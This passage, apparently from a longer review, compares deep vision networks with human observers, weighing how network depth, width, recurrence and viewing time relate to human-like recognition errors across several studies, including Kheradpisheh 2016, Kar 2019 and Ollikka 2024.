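| BiT-M ResNet-50, -101 | depth | 65.4%, 67.2% | 0.240, 0.252 |
| BiT-M ResNet-50, -101, triple width | depth | 67.9%, 68.2% | 0.228, 0.204 |
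| ResNet-50, standard and double width | width | 55.9%, 56.6% | 0.208, 0.176 |
| ResNet-101, standard and double width | width | 58.3%, 58.3% | 0.192, 0.187 |
| BiT-M ResNet-50, standard and triple width | width | 65.4%, 67.9% | 0.240, 0.228 |
| BiT-M ResNet-101, standard and triple width | width | 67.2%, 68.2% | 0.252, 0.204 |
| BiT-M ResNet-152, double and quadruple width | width | 69.4%, 68.8% | 0.243, 0.233 |
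| SimCLR ResNet-50, standard, double and quadruple width | width | 59.6%, 64.4%, 67.7% | 0.179, 0.180, 0.179 |

Extra depth had no consistent effect on kappa. Between the shallowest and deepest networks in each row, kappa rose slightly in four of the six comparisons and fell in two. Extra width never raised kappa noticeably and lowered it in five of the six comparisons. A lower maximum possible kappa doesn't explain these falls. People's accuracy was a little over 70%, and in most rows the larger network was closer to that level, which should have made a high kappa easier to reach.

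The table has no error bars, but the same appendix includes a second ordinary ResNet-50, trained by another group, whose kappa with people was 0.178 instead of 0.208. Two networks with the same depth, width and training images can therefore differ by 0.030, which is a rough estimate of the noise. Only two of the changes in the table are larger than that, and both are drops after widening. Widening may slightly reduce kappa, but this is weak evidence.

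Adversarial training had a larger effect than almost any change of depth or width on how closely networks' errors matched people's. When ResNet-50s were trained against stronger attacks, their errors became more like people's (kappa rose from 0.178 to 0.240), but their accuracy on the altered images fell from 54.5% to 50.1%.

### Changes of viewpoint

Most of the alterations in these experiments don't change the object's pose. The best-known argument that deeper networks are more human-like comes from an experiment on viewpoint, *Deep Networks Can Resemble Human Feed-forward Vision in Invariant Object Recognition* (Kheradpisheh, Ghodrati and colleagues, 2016). The researchers placed 3-D models of aeroplanes, animals, cars, motorcycles and ships on plain or photographic backgrounds, and varied the objects' size, position and orientation by increasing amounts over seven levels. People saw each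 image for 25 milliseconds, and a mask followed 25 milliseconds later. The researchers trained a linear probe on each layer of the eight networks to get their answers.

Kheradpisheh and colleagues found that depth did not help when images had photographic backgrounds and the viewpoint varied least. A classifier working directly on the pixels beat most of the networks, and accuracy peaked at the second layer in nearly all the networks. When the viewpoint varied most, only the best of the shallower networks matched people, and a 19-layer network did better than people. The study concluded that deeper networks were usually better and more human-like, but only when the viewpoint varied a lot.

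The comparison between layers supports this better than the comparison between networks. Seven of the eight networks had eight or nine layers, so the evidence for very deep networks comes from only one network, which also had smaller filters than the others. One of the weakest networks, Overfeat, had nine layers. Training the probes on images from the experiment also made the task easier than labelling unfamiliar images without help.

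The errors also did not clearly become more human-like with depth. The researchers compared how often people and networks mistook one category for another, which is a coarser measure than kappa. Among the shallower networks, the three most accurate had the most human-like confusions. The researchers also tested whether each network treated images as similar when people gave similar answers to them. The 19-layer network and an eight-layer network had the two highest correlations with people, but both were only about 0.2.

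Another experiment from the same year suggests that a network can process an image more than people do in a brief glance. Eberhardt, Cader and Serre asked people to decide quickly whether photographs showed an animal, and compared their decisions with those of classifiers attached to successive stages of three deep networks. The classifiers became more accurate towards the later stages, where they did better than the people, but human decisions agreed best with those from the middle stages. The later stages apparently used features that people didn't need, or didn't have time to use, for such a simple decision.

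A recent result on network size concerns memory as well as vision. In *Pixels over Symbols*, Bai, Lei and colleagues (2026) asked people and networks whether pictures shown one after another matched in category, identity or position. Each network had a fixed, pre-trained vision network followed by a smaller network that kept track of the sequence. The researchers correlated the networks' responses with people's across trials, a measure that closely tracked kappa.

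Bai and colleagues enlarged the part of their networks that remembers pictures. In one type of network, widening this part beyond 128 units improved accuracy but didn't make the responses more human-like. In a transformer version, similarity to people fell as the network grew. The choice of vision network mattered more, and those trained by CLIP's method generally gave more human-like responses than those trained on ImageNet labels. But these results don't show what a deeper or wider vision network would do, because the enlarged part was the memory.

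### Can depth stand in for time?

People recognise some images only when they have more time to look. This may be partly because later visual areas in the brain send signals back to earlier ones, so the same cells can process an image several times. Similarly, a network that applied one layer four times would do the same arithmetic as a four-layer network whose layers shared their weights. Extra layers might therefore help a network in some of the ways that extra time helps a person.

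The main evidence comes from monkeys. Kar, Kubilius and colleagues (*Nature Neuroscience*, 2019) found hundreds of images that primates recognised better than feed-forward networks did. They recorded activity in the inferior temporal cortex, a late stage of the brain's object-recognition pathway, for these images and for control images that primates recognised about equally well. Activity that identified the object appeared about 30 milliseconds later for the images that were difficult for the networks, which suggests that the brain needed further rounds of processing.

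Feed-forward networks predicted these late responses poorly, but very deep networks and shallower recurrent networks, which reuse their layers, predicted them better. Kar and colleagues took this as a sign that extra layers and repeated processing can serve a similar function. However, they had chosen the images based on where networks failed, and a network could predict a cell's late response without making the same mistakes as the animal.

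CORnet-S, a recurrent network designed to resemble the brain's visual areas, had the best overall score on a benchmark of how well networks match neural and behavioural data. In the 2020 study, however, its errors on cue-conflict images were no more human-like than ResNet-50's, despite its repeated processing. Its average kappa with people was 0.066, compared with 0.068 for ResNet-50, and its kappa with ResNet-50 was 0.711.

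Ollikka, Abbas and colleagues (2024), in *A comparison between humans and AI at recognizing objects in unusual poses*, varied how long people could look at images of objects. They rendered 3-D models of 51 objects, upright and rotated, without a background. Twelve people saw the images for 40 milliseconds and another twelve for 150 milliseconds, followed by a flickering mask. Everyone then saw the same images again with no time limit. Each time, the viewer chose between two names for the object, so guessing would give 50% accuracy.

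| Observers | Upright objects | Rotated objects |
|---|---|---|
| People, no time limit | 98.0% | 98.9% |
| People, 150 milliseconds | 98.0% | 88.4% |
| People, 40 milliseconds | 90.2% | 69.8% |
| Five vision networks, average | 99.6% | 67.1% |

People did as badly as the networks only when viewing time was limited to 40 milliseconds. With no time limit, they took about two seconds on average, and the odd poses made no measurable difference. This helps explain why the 2021 study found that networks matched people, since its viewers had only 200 milliseconds and most of its alterations affected texture or colour rather than pose.

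The choice of images put the networks at some disadvantage. The researchers used another network, EfficientNet, to pick the rotated views, and it had mislabelled nearly half of them. The five tested networks averaged 54.2% on the mislabelled views and 80.0% on the rest. But people with unlimited time were almost always right even on the views that EfficientNet had labelled correctly, so the choice of images doesn't explain the whole gap between people and networks. Gemini 1.5 Flash, a 2024 model that processes both images and text, did not show this gap, scoring 97.7% on the rotated objects.

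People who saw an image for 40 milliseconds were as accurate as the networks but made different errors. The networks agreed with one another significantly more than with these viewers, and views that had fooled EfficientNet also tended to fool the other networks but not people. All five networks mislabelled a rotated stretcher as a matchstick, perhaps because of its thin legs, while most people recognised it. None of the networks mislabelled a jellyfish, but most people did, perhaps because they had time to see only that it was shaped like a lampshade. Ollikka and colleagues suggest that people rely on the overall structure of an object even in a very short glance, while networks rely more on its details.

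If adding layers had the same effect as giving people more time to look, the errors of shallow networks should resemble those people make after a brief glance, and the errors of deeper networks those they make after a longer look. The unusual-poses experiment didn't test this, because its five networks differed in training and design as well as depth. Extra depth would also help most with the images that have the longest minimum viewing times. In Mayo and colleagues' results, however, the deeper ResNets improved about as much on ObjectNet images with the shortest viewing times as on those with the longest.
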